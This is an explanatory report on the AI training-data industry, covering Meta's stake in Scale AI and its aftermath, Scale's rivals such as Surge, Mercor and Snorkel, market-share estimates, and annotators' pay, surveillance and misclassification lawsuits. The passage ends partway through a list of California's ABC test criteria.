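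David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that the non-voting stake was a smart choice and gave Meta "a lot of protection". But Semafor's *Meta takes stake in AI firm in race to catch up* (2025) described the deal as apparently structured to evade antitrust scrutiny. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Meta could call the deal whatever it wanted, but that regulators should block it if it "unlawfully squashes competition".

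Regulators could still have investigated. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) pointed to two sections of the Clayton Act, a US competition law. Section 7 covers mergers and share purchases that harm competition, and Section 8 covers people who help run two competing companies. Wang stayed on Scale's board while working for Meta, which made Section 8 relevant, but a case would have been hard to win because Meta did not sell labelled data.

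Recent precedents also favoured Meta. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to use the models of the startup Inflection and hire most of its staff. Amazon hired the top executives and researchers of another startup, Adept. The FTC made inquiries about both deals but had taken no action over either by June 2025. However, the Justice Department had begun looking into a similar arrangement between Google and the chatbot maker Character.AI.

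A minority stake also let Scale present itself to customers as independent. Reuters reported that Scale would restrict the information Wang could see as a director. That mattered because many of Scale's largest customers were Meta's rivals.

### What Meta wanted

Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, had fallen short of expectations, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting people for the new lab. Ina Fried of Axios called Scale "an unusual target" for a superintelligence project, since it had built its business on the more manual side of AI. But *Meta Befriends Scale AI* credits Wang, whom Meta hired, with expertise in training and testing models, and few people outside the AI labs had seen as much of what data the labs were ordering.

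Wang took about ten Scale employees with him to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Meta paid 22 times what Microsoft had paid in the Inflection deal and got far fewer people, though it also received a large stake in a working business. If Scale's value later fell back to $13.8 billion, Meta's shares would be worth about $6.8 billion, and Meta would have paid about $7.6 billion for everything else in the deal.

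The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, ten months after the deal (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*). Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, with large improvements in coding and in operating a computer (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the company's most capable models yet, designed for agents that do personal and professional tasks. Muse Ember, the smallest model in the family, came out in November. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), it matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a widely used index of model ability, at about a third of the cost per task.

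Meta recovered from Llama 4 while Wang was in charge. It is hard to say how much of the credit is his, because Meta was hiring other researchers at the same time.

Meta may also have wanted Scale's data. Wilson Sonsini said the agreement would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Meta got priority access to Scale's data operations. But Meta was already a customer, and $14.35 billion was far too much for a supply contract. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, and at that rate it would have taken about 70 years to spend what Meta paid.

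Scale did not meet all of Meta's needs either. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta drafted some of its own elite engineers to label data, which helped cause a revolt in a unit of 6,500 people. Meta evidently wanted data from people whose skills were hard to buy. A lab would most want to secure this kind of data, and Meta still did not have enough of it a year after buying 49% of Scale.

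Finally, Meta may have made the deal to deny rivals a supplier, though this would have been a weak strategy. Several rivals did stop or reduce their orders, and Meta must have foreseen that some would. But they already bought from other vendors and could move work within weeks, and each lost order reduced the value of Meta's shares in Scale. Reuters also thought the terms looked designed to avoid cutting competitors off.

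The terms suggest that Meta mainly wanted to hire Wang, because it could have bought more data as an ordinary customer. Paying the other shareholders also made it easier for him to leave a company in which they had invested so much. Better data was probably a secondary benefit.

### Google, OpenAI and the other labs

News of the deal leaked on 10 June, two days before the announcement, and Google was talking to Scale's competitors that same week. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google wanted to move all its key contracts away from Scale. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue.

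Labs also worried about what Scale knew of their research. To get a model's answers rated, a lab has to give the vendor access to the model, often before release, along with instructions that reveal what it is trying to improve. Five people told Reuters that labs feared their research priorities and plans would reach Meta. Their contracts let them leave quickly, so Scale had little time to persuade them that its safeguards worked.

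Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and xAI was looking to leave. Carmakers and government agencies were likely to stay because they did not compete with Meta in building general-purpose models.

On Friday 13 June, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". But by the following Thursday a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The spokesperson said that the process had begun before the deal, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI now needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide.

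Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* dates OpenAI's withdrawal to shortly after the deal. The earlier date, before the deal, is better supported, because people familiar with the matter gave it to Reuters before OpenAI confirmed it. Google had also been spreading its orders among more vendors for over a year. For both companies, the deal sped up a change already under way, and competitors such as Mercor were ready to take the work.

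In June, Scale responded publicly that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customer data. In a public interview in September, reported in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege said, "We've grown every single month since the deal happened."

It is less clear which labs came back. Early in 2026, Scale said that its data business had performed best in the second half of 2025 and was now profitable, and described its customers as "the world's leading AI labs" (Scale AI, 2026). In July 2026 it claimed "many of the major frontier labs" as customers without naming any. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs Scale's data team serves. The two companies may have kept or resumed some work with Scale, or Faisal may have been repeating an old customer list. Meta's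 larger orders probably also made up for part of the loss.

Scale's links with Meta have not loosened. In June 2025 Wilson Sonsini described Wang as a director of Scale, and by July 2026 Scale AI (2026) identified him as chairman of its board. A lab that sends Scale an unreleased model is therefore dealing with a company whose chairman runs AI at Meta.

### The July 2025 layoffs

About a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report, Scale planned to hire in other areas at the same time, mainly in sales to companies and governments.

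In a memo quoted by GovTech, Droege told employees that Scale had expanded its generative AI teams too quickly over the previous year, creating "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy, and unhelpful confusion about the team's mission". Scale later reorganised the unit's 16 groups into five.

Over-hiring is a believable reason for the cuts, since Scale had planned for $2 billion in revenue in 2025 and had presumably hired accordingly. But the cuts came a month after Google, its largest customer, decided to leave, and they affected the teams that served the labs. If Scale already had too many people for $2 billion of sales, the doubt over Google's $200 million would have made the surplus larger.

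Some contractors on Outlier, Scale's platform for specialists, told Business Insider that there was less work. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* also reported that investors had significantly lowered their valuations of Scale.

### From data to applications

Droege's main decision was to move investment away from data labelling and towards building AI systems for large organisations, which Scale calls its applications business. Forbes says its customers include the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the film company Paramount and the network equipment maker Cisco. The business grew out of Scale's existing work for the Pentagon.

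Mohamed, in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, explains what Scale sells to governments. Suppose a ministry wants software that checks permit applications against national regulations. A general chatbot will give a fluent answer, but the ministry has no basis for trusting it. Scale usually takes an existing model from an AI lab, leaves it unchanged, and builds the rest of the system around it, including the ministry's structured records, the instructions that go with each request, the tools the model can use, and test cases with rubrics.

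Scale's staff start by agreeing the rubrics for the tests with the agency. They then test an early version, change the instructions and test again. Mohamed says this typically raises the score from around 70% to the high 80s or low 90s without any change to the model. The whole test should run in under ten minutes so the team can repeat it after every change.

Scale's specialists already wrote rubrics and test cases for the labs, but most of its annotators are less useful for building applications. Mohamed writes that a system needs no training data if it reaches its target without retraining the model. Applications therefore gave Scale a business that did not depend on Meta's rivals or on a large number of contractors.

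Droege said the applications business was bringing in $200 million to $300 million by September 2025, and he called the data business "very, very large". Axios first reported the applications figure as applying to each of Scale's main lines of business, then corrected the article.

Much of the new work came from governments. In 2025 Scale won a US Army contract worth $99 million and a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million. By spring 2026 it had announced that its Pentagon partnership would expand to $500 million, and in April it bought ICG Solutions to add to its national security business. It also built applications for government bodies in Qatar, and said that the Middle East was its fastest-growing region.

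The data business also found some customers that did not compete with Meta. Scale signed up ten robotics companies in 2025 and delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robots and other machines that work in the physical world.

### How much Scale earned in 2025

Published figures for Scale's 2025 sales range from just under $1 billion to about $2 billion, mainly because they measure different things.

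| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Sacra's estimate of the run rate at the end of 2024 |
| $2 billion | Scale's forecast for 2025, as of April 2025 |
| About $2 billion | 2025 revenue according to Staley |
| Over $1 billion | New business in 2025, according to Scale AI |
| Just under $1 billion | 2025 revenue, as Scale gave it to Forbes |

Forbes has the best figure for Scale's 2025 revenue, just under $1 billion. It came from Scale, which had no reason to understate it, and it fits with the $2.5 billion that Scale told Forbes it had brought in over its entire history. Subtracting the 2025 figure, $870 million for 2024 and $335 million for 2023 leaves about $300 million for all earlier years, which is plausible for a company that expected $100 million over 12 months in 2021. If Scale had earned $2 billion in 2025, its revenue for those three years alone would exceed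 the total by $700 million.

Staley's figure is probably the April forecast, repeated as though Scale had met it. The "over $1B in new business" in Scale's update most likely means contracts that customers signed during the year, with some of the money arriving later.

Scale's revenue therefore grew by at most 15% in 2025, after growing 160% the year before. This was its highest annual revenue so far, but about half of the forecast.

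Droege's claim of growth in every month since the deal can also be true. Sacra's run rate works out to sales of $125 million a month at the end of 2024, while just under $1 billion for 2025 is about $83 million a month. Sales must have dropped sharply, and could then have grown each month from a lower level. Scale says that both of its businesses did better in the second half of the year. If that refers to sales, the first half brought in less than $500 million, so much of the drop came before Meta's deal. That would fit with OpenAI already winding down its orders and Google spreading its orders among more vendors. Sacra's estimate may also have been too high.

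### A new chief executive and more cuts

In May 2026 Forbes reported that Scale's staff saw Droege as its long-term leader despite his "interim" title. But on 30 July Scale named Francis deSouza as CEO, and he started on 10 August. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and had earlier run the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, noted that his career had been in selling to businesses and that he had no background in AI research, and took the appointment as a sign of where Scale was heading.

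Scale said at the time that applications would overtake its data business within 18 months, or by about the end of January 2028. In Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), deSouza said the need for data labelling would keep growing along with the need for applications, though some reports treat Scale's forecast as a plan to leave data labelling.

The 18-month forecast could come true without the data business shrinking. Suppose applications earned $250 million in 2025, the middle of Droege's range, which leaves about $750 million for data. Scale expected applications revenue to roughly double in 2026. If it doubled again in 2027, it would reach $1 billion, passing data revenue even if that had stayed at $750 million.

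Scale's target for 2026 suggests that its data sales could shrink. Faisal reports that the company was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue. If applications earned $500 million and the total was only slightly over $1 billion, data sales would have fallen by almost a third. This is a rough estimate, because Scale may beat the target by a wide margin and Droege's figure may have been a run rate instead of a full year's revenue.

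In the first week of December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and test their most advanced models. Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesman, said the company was still investing in this business and was restructuring the team "to better serve the evolving needs" of its customers. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, down from roughly 1,400 before the 2025 layoffs. It had hired more than 500 people in 2025, so many of those who worked there when Meta invested must have left.

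Scale will also get a new finance chief, Paul Vogel, on 11 January 2027 (Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026)). Vogel, formerly of Spotify and the clothing company VF Corporation, helped design Spotify's 2018 stock market listing. That experience would be useful if Scale's shareholders, including Meta, wanted to sell their shares.

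## Which companies took Scale's place, and how do they differ?

Surge AI had overtaken Scale before Meta bought its stake in Scale. Surge's 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion, compared with Scale's $870 million, according to Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025). Mercor then overtook them both, passing a $2 billion annual revenue run rate in June 2026. By spring 2026, Handshake, a job site for students, was also selling about as much training data as Scale.

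### Surge AI

Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google and Meta, founded Surge in 2020 because he was unhappy with the quality of crowd labelling. According to the *Surge AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Surge's early projects dealt with search results, recommendations and content moderation. A moderator must decide whether a post is a threat or a joke, which depends more on careful reading than on speed. Scale was still mostly drawing boxes around cars, so Surge had more relevant experience when AI labs began ordering judgements of chatbot replies.

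Surge's software matches annotators to tasks by expertise. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* explains that a lab can ask for a narrow type of worker. As the work goes on, Surge tracks how well each person does on questions with known answers, how often annotators agree, and a trust score for each worker. Continuous tracking addresses a problem OpenAI had in 2019, when careless answers often entered training before Scale caught the people who wrote them.

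Chen argues that most of the industry misunderstands quality. His example is an eight-line poem about the moon. A checker who confirms only the length and subject will pass a mediocre poem. Chen wants annotators who can tell whether the poem is good. This is a sales argument that buyers cannot easily test, because good readers disagree about poems and a lab has no answer key. A lab that pays extra for this kind of quality is relying largely on the vendor's reputation.

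Contrary Research's *Surge AI* says Surge has contracts with most of the leading labs and helped train Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It reports that Surge has more than a million labellers and experts, while Sacra reports about 50,000 expert contractors. The larger number probably includes everyone who has signed up. Surge recruits through subsidiaries with other names, such as Data Annotation, much as Scale did with Remotasks.

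Surge grew without venture capital because it was profitable and employed very few people directly. Sacra estimates its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, from about 12 labs. That is about $11 million for each of Surge's roughly 110 employees, compared with around $620,000 for each of Scale's approximately 1,400. Scale was also paying for government sales teams and software products that Surge did not have. While Surge waited for customers to pay, it had to pay annotators out of earlier profits, whereas Mercor and Scale could use their investors' money.

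In July 2025, a few weeks after the Meta deal, Reuters reported that Surge was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of more than $15 billion. Part of the money would have gone to employees selling shares. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz, Warburg Pincus and TPG were in talks with Surge. The round does not seem to have closed, since Contrary Research puts Surge's outside capital at zero and, according to a March 2026 copy of its wiki entry, the company has never taken any.

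*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's valuation at up to $30 billion, but that figure comes from the same unfinished talks, so no investor has paid it. It also reports that Chen owns 75% of the company, so he can turn investors down without asking many other shareholders.

Surge's revenue was $1.4 billion in 2025, about 17% more than Sacra's estimate for 2024. That was slow growth for a year in which Google was moving contracts away from Scale. Mercor, which started from almost nothing, added more than $300 million that year, while Surge added roughly $200 million. The labs that left Scale evidently did not all go to Surge, the largest alternative.

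### Mercor

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha met on a school debating team and founded Mercor in 2023, when all three were 19. They later dropped out of Georgetown and Harvard. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the industry, describes the early company as "essentially a staffing agency", except that language models read the CVs and held the interviews. Mercor found engineers abroad for technology companies, and within months it had a run rate of $1 million and a small profit.

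Scale helped bring Mercor, its future rival, into the market. In early 2024 it asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, because AI labs wanted models that could write code and Scale's existing workforce had mostly done other things. Other AI developers made so many similar requests that Mercor changed its business, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who do this work.

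Mercor filled a gap between recruitment firms and labelling companies. Contrary Research points out that recruitment firms took months to find specialists, while labelling companies such as Appen could supply many people but little expertise. Automated interviews let Mercor screen specialists in bulk. A vendor that needs 1,200 engineers and accepts one candidate in five has to hold 6,000 interviews. One recruiter holding 16 a day would need 375 working days, but a language model can hold them all in the same week.

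Mercor now advertises a network of more than five million experts. About 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, work in a given week, so most are people it could call on rather than regular workers. The large network is still useful when a lab suddenly wants Mandarin-speaking lawyers, because Mercor may already have interviewed some.

The venture firm Felicis led the October 2025 round, in which Mercor raised $350 million at a $10 billion valuation. By July 2026 Mercor was discussing raising $500 million at $20 billion, and in November it raised $750 million. Riley notes that Mercor named no lead investor for that round. The chipmaker Nvidia and the software companies Salesforce and Zoom took part. Nvidia gains if more companies train their own models, and Mercor hopes to sell them help with that.

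Foody says the plan is to start from a capable open model, which anyone can download, and train it further on one company's own work. Hiremath argues that a model can do well on public tests and still fail on the rules and exceptions of a particular business. Mercor expects to get more revenue from AI startups and large companies than from the labs by 2028, according to 茄子, though the labs still supplied about nine-tenths of its revenue in early 2026.

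Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026, which spared it from building its own copies of business software for RL environments or leaving part of each order to another vendor. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, raises a question about the purchase because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune. He was therefore on both sides of the sale. A higher price would have paid him more as a Deeptune shareholder, and Mercor's other shareholders would have borne most of the cost. Companies usually handle such conflicts by having directors with no stake in the target approve the price.

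### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco on 3 September 2025. Ling had looked after customers as Scale's head of engagement management and had joined Mercor the month before. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's claim that he copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleged that he met Foody while still working for Scale.

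The documents contained strategies for dealing with customers, including one large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). A competitor could learn from such documents what a lab pays, what it has complained about and which projects it plans next.

In a statement reported in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, Mercor said that Ling had told it about old documents in his personal drive, that it had never opened them, and that it was investigating. Six days earlier, it had offered to have Ling destroy them. It also said it had hired many former Scale employees but had "no interest in any of Scale's trade secrets".

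The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Mercor used the documents. Mercor's growth is poor evidence that it did, because labs had been leaving Scale since June for reasons unrelated to Ling. Emails or sales proposals that repeated Scale's plans would be much better evidence. No judgment or settlement seems to have been reported since.

### Recruiters that became data vendors

Like several other rivals, Turing began by matching people with jobs. It started in 2018 by recruiting remote software engineers for American companies, then used the same engineers to produce coding data for AI labs. It raised $111 million at a valuation of $2.2 billion in March 2025. Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* estimates its revenue at $300 million. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* says that Turing also sells synthetic data, which models generate. Turing's engineers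 were an advantage when labs mostly wanted code, but less of one when labs began ordering work from doctors and bankers.

Handshake started in 2014 as a website where university students look for jobs and internships. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in 2022, before it sold any training data, and it opened its AI business in 2025. Universities had already brought it millions of students and graduates, so it could find doctoral researchers in a given subject without advertising for them. Sacra estimates that Handshake had a gross run rate of $1.1 billion by April 2026. In January 2026 the company bought Cleanlab, whose software looks for wrong labels in datasets, to help it move into model testing and RL environments.

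Ali Ansari's company micro1 took nearly the same path as Mercor on a smaller scale. It built an AI interviewer, Zara, to help companies hire engineers, and then began recruiting experts for AI labs. It raised $35 million at a $500 million valuation in September 2025, and in December it said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

### Snorkel AI

Snorkel AI entered the business after first selling software that reduced the need for annotators. Researchers from Stanford's AI laboratory founded it in 2019. With their method, an expert writes rules instead of labelling examples one by one. For a bank sorting its emails, one rule might be that any message containing "stolen card" is a fraud report. The rules are often wrong, so a statistical program estimates how reliable each one is, largely from how often they agree, and combines their labels.

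For example, one rule that is right 90% of the time might mark an email as fraud, while two others, each right 60% of the time, mark it as ordinary. If fraud and ordinary emails are equally common and the rules make their mistakes independently, the odds of fraud are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3), or 4 to 1. The program therefore goes against the majority and labels the email as fraud with 80% confidence.

A short list of rules is enough to sort emails but not to judge a legal memo. In 2025 Snorkel switched to selling finished datasets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts, according to Deutscher. They write tasks and check models' work against rubrics that can run to several pages. When two reviewers score the same answer differently, Snorkel takes this as a sign that the rubric is unclear and rewrites it.

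Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, said in September 2026 that the new business had grown more than 18-fold in under a year, to a run rate of $375 million, so it must have started at about $20 million. The venture firms Insight and S32 led that month's $350 million round, and Alphabet's venture fund GV joined it. Mean CEO (2026), a startup blog, puts Snorkel's 2025 valuation at $1.3 billion, so the valuation rose 2.7-fold in about a year.

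### Chinese data vendors

Chinese investors began backing similar companies roughly six months after American ones. The best known is UniPat, founded in late 2025 by Li Kuan, who had worked on training Alibaba's Qwen models and preparing their training data. In September 2026 Alibaba was negotiating to lead a $300 million investment that would value UniPat at $2.5 billion, with Tencent and Sequoia China as possible co-investors. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, notes that the AI lab Moonshot was worth about the same two years earlier, when it was struggling to raise money.

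UniPat designs realistic tests for AI models and makes the training data to go with them. Its Echo system has a model estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result, and uses the outcomes as feedback. The method needs no annotator to supply the answers, and the model cannot have seen them in its training data.

虎嗅's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026) reports that the system was right on 63.2% of political forecasts and that four of its agents made money in live trading. Neither result alone is strong evidence of skill, because a forecaster who always picks the favourite will be right well over half the time on easy questions, and four profitable agents could be luck if the trial was short.

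According to the same article, outside customers may not trust a company that both trains models and grades them. Alibaba's investment would make this worse, since UniPat would be grading models made by its largest backer's rivals. Scale has a similar problem with Meta.

Other young Chinese vendors include Humanlaya and Copula Lab. Osawa reports in *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that one Chinese company reached that valuation on $30 million of orders. That is about 33 times its orders, compared with 11 times expected revenue for Mercor. Its investors are probably betting that Chinese labs will want a local supplier and that prices will hold.

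硅星人Pro reports that a record of how a user worked through a task in an app now sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full recording of a workplace task for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). American labs mostly pay $200 to $2,000 for an RL task, so Chinese vendors are not especially cheap. One founder of a profitable app was tempted to sell his users' data after a friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek told him the data would earn more than the app.

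Chinese labs have also become more careful buyers. Some now run ablations, training one model with a vendor's data and another without it, then comparing the two. Some have blacklisted suppliers for bad data. bayesiansapien (2026), which summarises a visit to several labs, reports that in spring 2026 they were building much of their RL data themselves because the local data industry's work was poor.

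American vendors also compete strongly in China. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). This figure is rough because it comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from Tencent and ByteDance executives. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese labs supplied only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an Asian office in 2027, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

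### The rivals compared

| Company | Origin | Funding | Source of annotators | Main product | Latest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Labelling for search and moderation, 2020 | No outside capital | Own platforms, such as Data Annotation | Preference and expert data | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Mercor | Hiring tool, 2023 | $750 million at $20 billion, November 2026 | Applicants screened by AI interview | Expert tasks, rubrics and RL environments | $3 billion run rate, October 2026 (estimate) |
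| Turing | Remote engineers, 2018 | $111 million at $2.2 billion, March 2025 | Software engineers | Coding data | $300 million (estimate) |
| Handshake | Student job site, 2014 | Valued at $3.5 billion in 2022 | Students and graduates | Expert data | $1.1 billion gross run rate, April 2026 (estimate) |
| micro1 | Hiring tool | $35 million at $500 million, September 2025 | Applicants screened by AI interview | Expert data | Over $100 million recurring, December 2025 |
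| Snorkel AI | Stanford labelling software, 2019 | $350 million at $3.5 billion, September 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts | Datasets, rubrics and environments | $375 million run rate, September 2026 |
| UniPat | Former Qwen staff, 2025 | In talks for $300 million at $2.5 billion, September 2026 | Experts, and real events for forecasting | Model tests and RL data | Not published |

Mercor, Handshake and Snorkel all started in other businesses but now sell some mixture of expert tasks, grading and environments, so a lab can buy much the same thing from any of them. The companies differ more in how they find people. For example, Handshake has an advantage in recruiting doctoral students, and Turing in recruiting programmers.

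### Do four firms hold three-quarters of the market?

Dagher uses the industry count that gives four American companies more than 75% of the market as part of an argument that the United States could restrict sales of training data to China. The four companies' share depends heavily on how the market is defined.

The four largest companies by revenue are probably Mercor (a $2 billion run rate in June 2026), Surge ($1.4 billion), Handshake ($1.1 billion) and Scale (just under $1 billion). Together they total about $5.5 billion, while Snorkel, Turing, AfterQuery and micro1 had roughly $900 million between them. The top four would hold 86% of the market if it consisted only of these eight companies. Their share would fall to 75% if all other vendors had about another $950 million in sales, which is plausible given the dozens of small environment makers and older firms such as Appen. A 75% share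 is therefore believable for American vendors that sell human-made data to AI developers, though the total mixes figures from different dates.

Market shares are very different under broader definitions. Futurum's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* puts Scale's share of "AI data and feature services" at 7.6%, on revenue of $1.13 billion. That implies a total market of about $15 billion, of which the same four companies would hold 37%. The category must include a lot of software and services that none of them sells.

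Some published estimates of the market's size are too small to be useful. Mean CEO quotes an estimate by Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, that the whole data-labelling market will be worth $2.32 billion in 2026. Mercor's expected revenue for that year, about $1.9 billion, is more than 80% of that total. Adding Surge's 2025 sales would bring the two companies' combined revenue well above Mordor's figure. The estimate must either leave out most expert work or be wrong.

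These counts all exclude annotators whom labs hire directly, such as xAI's tutors, so a vendor's share of all human data work is smaller than its share of the work labs outsource.

Dagher's policy argument depends on the leading firms being hard to replace as well as large, but recent history suggests they are not hard to replace. By Sacra's estimates, Mercor's run rate at the end of 2024 was about 3% of Surge's revenue that year, yet by June 2026 Mercor had overtaken Surge. Handshake did not sell training data until 2025.

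## What is the work like for annotators?

About 30,000 people worked on Scale's tasks in the summer of 2019. Scale's sales and gross margin for that year imply direct costs of about $12.4 million. If all of that had gone to the annotators, they would have averaged about $410 each for the year. About 30,000 people now work through Mercor in a given week. In May 2026 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $14 million a week, or about $470 each, which is more than Scale's annotators averaged in all of 2019.

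Some of that gap comes from different ways of counting workers. Scale's total probably included people who tried a few tasks and gave up, whereas Mercor's covers only those who worked that week. The rest comes from the move from drawing boxes around cars to legal and medical work.

### Two workforces

The people who label images are mostly young and live in poorer countries. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are generally aged 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education, according to the news agency AFP. In *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), the German development agency GIZ links their conditions to high youth unemployment and weak regulation in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A graduate in Nairobi with no other offer may accept a rate that a graduate in Munich would refuse, so vendors can pay less there.

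Most of the research on this group relies on interviews and consultations. GIZ talked to workers, labour organisers, researchers and journalists for *Engineered precarities* (2026), its companion report on the software that manages the workers. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) with five organisers from the African Content Moderators Union, who have inside knowledge of the outsourcing firms and are campaigning against their practices. Studies like these are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

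The second workforce consists of specialists with degrees, whom vendors pay by the hour. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, or about 192,000 hours a week. Divided among 30,000 people, that is a little over six hours a week each, at an average of about $73 an hour. The figures come from different months, so the true averages could be somewhat different, but the work is clearly a sideline for most of these people.

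By most accounts, Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. If Scale had split the roughly $750 million its data business took in during 2025 equally among them, each would have received about $830. Most of them must therefore do little or no work.

A degree does not guarantee specialist tasks. Outlier recruits people in medicine, physics and economics with the line "Become the expert that AI learns from". But Down (2026) reported in the Guardian investigation *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Scale had paid tens of thousands of people for jobs such as combing through Instagram accounts, collecting copyrighted work and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography.

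### From sign-up to removal

Lawsuits and privacy complaints have made Outlier's process the best documented. New annotators must first prove their identity. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows it to ask for a driving licence, a social security number or another government document. An outside company, Persona, helps with the checks, which can include selfies and facial measurements. Scale can keep the results for up to two years after the person last uses the platform, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

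Scale has a practical reason to check annotators' identities, since a lab that orders work from a German chemist doesn't want it done by someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts, which sellers advertise on social media. European accounts presumably bring more work or better rates than those from poorer countries, so people elsewhere pay to work under a stranger's name.

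Outlier workers from Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany said the hours they spent on training and in meetings were mostly unpaid, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The article also cites a 2022 study that put unpaid time at 34% of the total. At that share, a posted rate of $15 an hour comes to $9.90 per hour worked, including unpaid time.

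Each paid task has a time allowance. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour for up to 30 minutes, and the annotator needs 50 minutes to do it properly. If pay stops after 30 minutes, the annotator earns $15, or $18 an hour. Former workers allege in lawsuits that Scale stopped paying once the allowance ran out. One also alleges that Scale's software didn't count meetings, phone calls or other work done away from the computer, according to Gazetteer SF, a local news site.

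On some projects, Outlier records the annotator's screen. According to a notice dated 19 August 2026, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include private messages and other open tabs. Scale says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and keeps video for up to 90 days. An annotator who refuses can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid sessions on those projects.

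Software examines the recordings, and Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay based on what the software finds. In severe cases, one image can be enough for this. Someone who works 20 hours a week on a monitored project produces about 1,200 images a week. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, it would wrongly flag that person about once every eight weeks.

Outlier also pays bonuses for speed. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who spent two years studying the platform for the Paris research group DiPLab, learned from interviews with workers that it offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleeping, a worker would have about seven minutes per task. His remarks come from a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises.

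The work can stop at any point, as it did for contractors on the Musen project when Mercor closed it in November 2025. Workers suing Scale say it moved them to lower-paying projects without notice.

### Employees or contractors?

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale, its top executives, including Wang, and the staffing firm HireArt in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour and a flexible schedule, then reduced or refused pay when projects ran over their time limits (Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025)). In the complaint, he called Scale's control over its workers "Orwellian".

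The case turned on whether annotators are employees. California employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, and independent contractors do not. The state's "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out:

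- the worker is free from the company's control
- the work is outside the company's usual business
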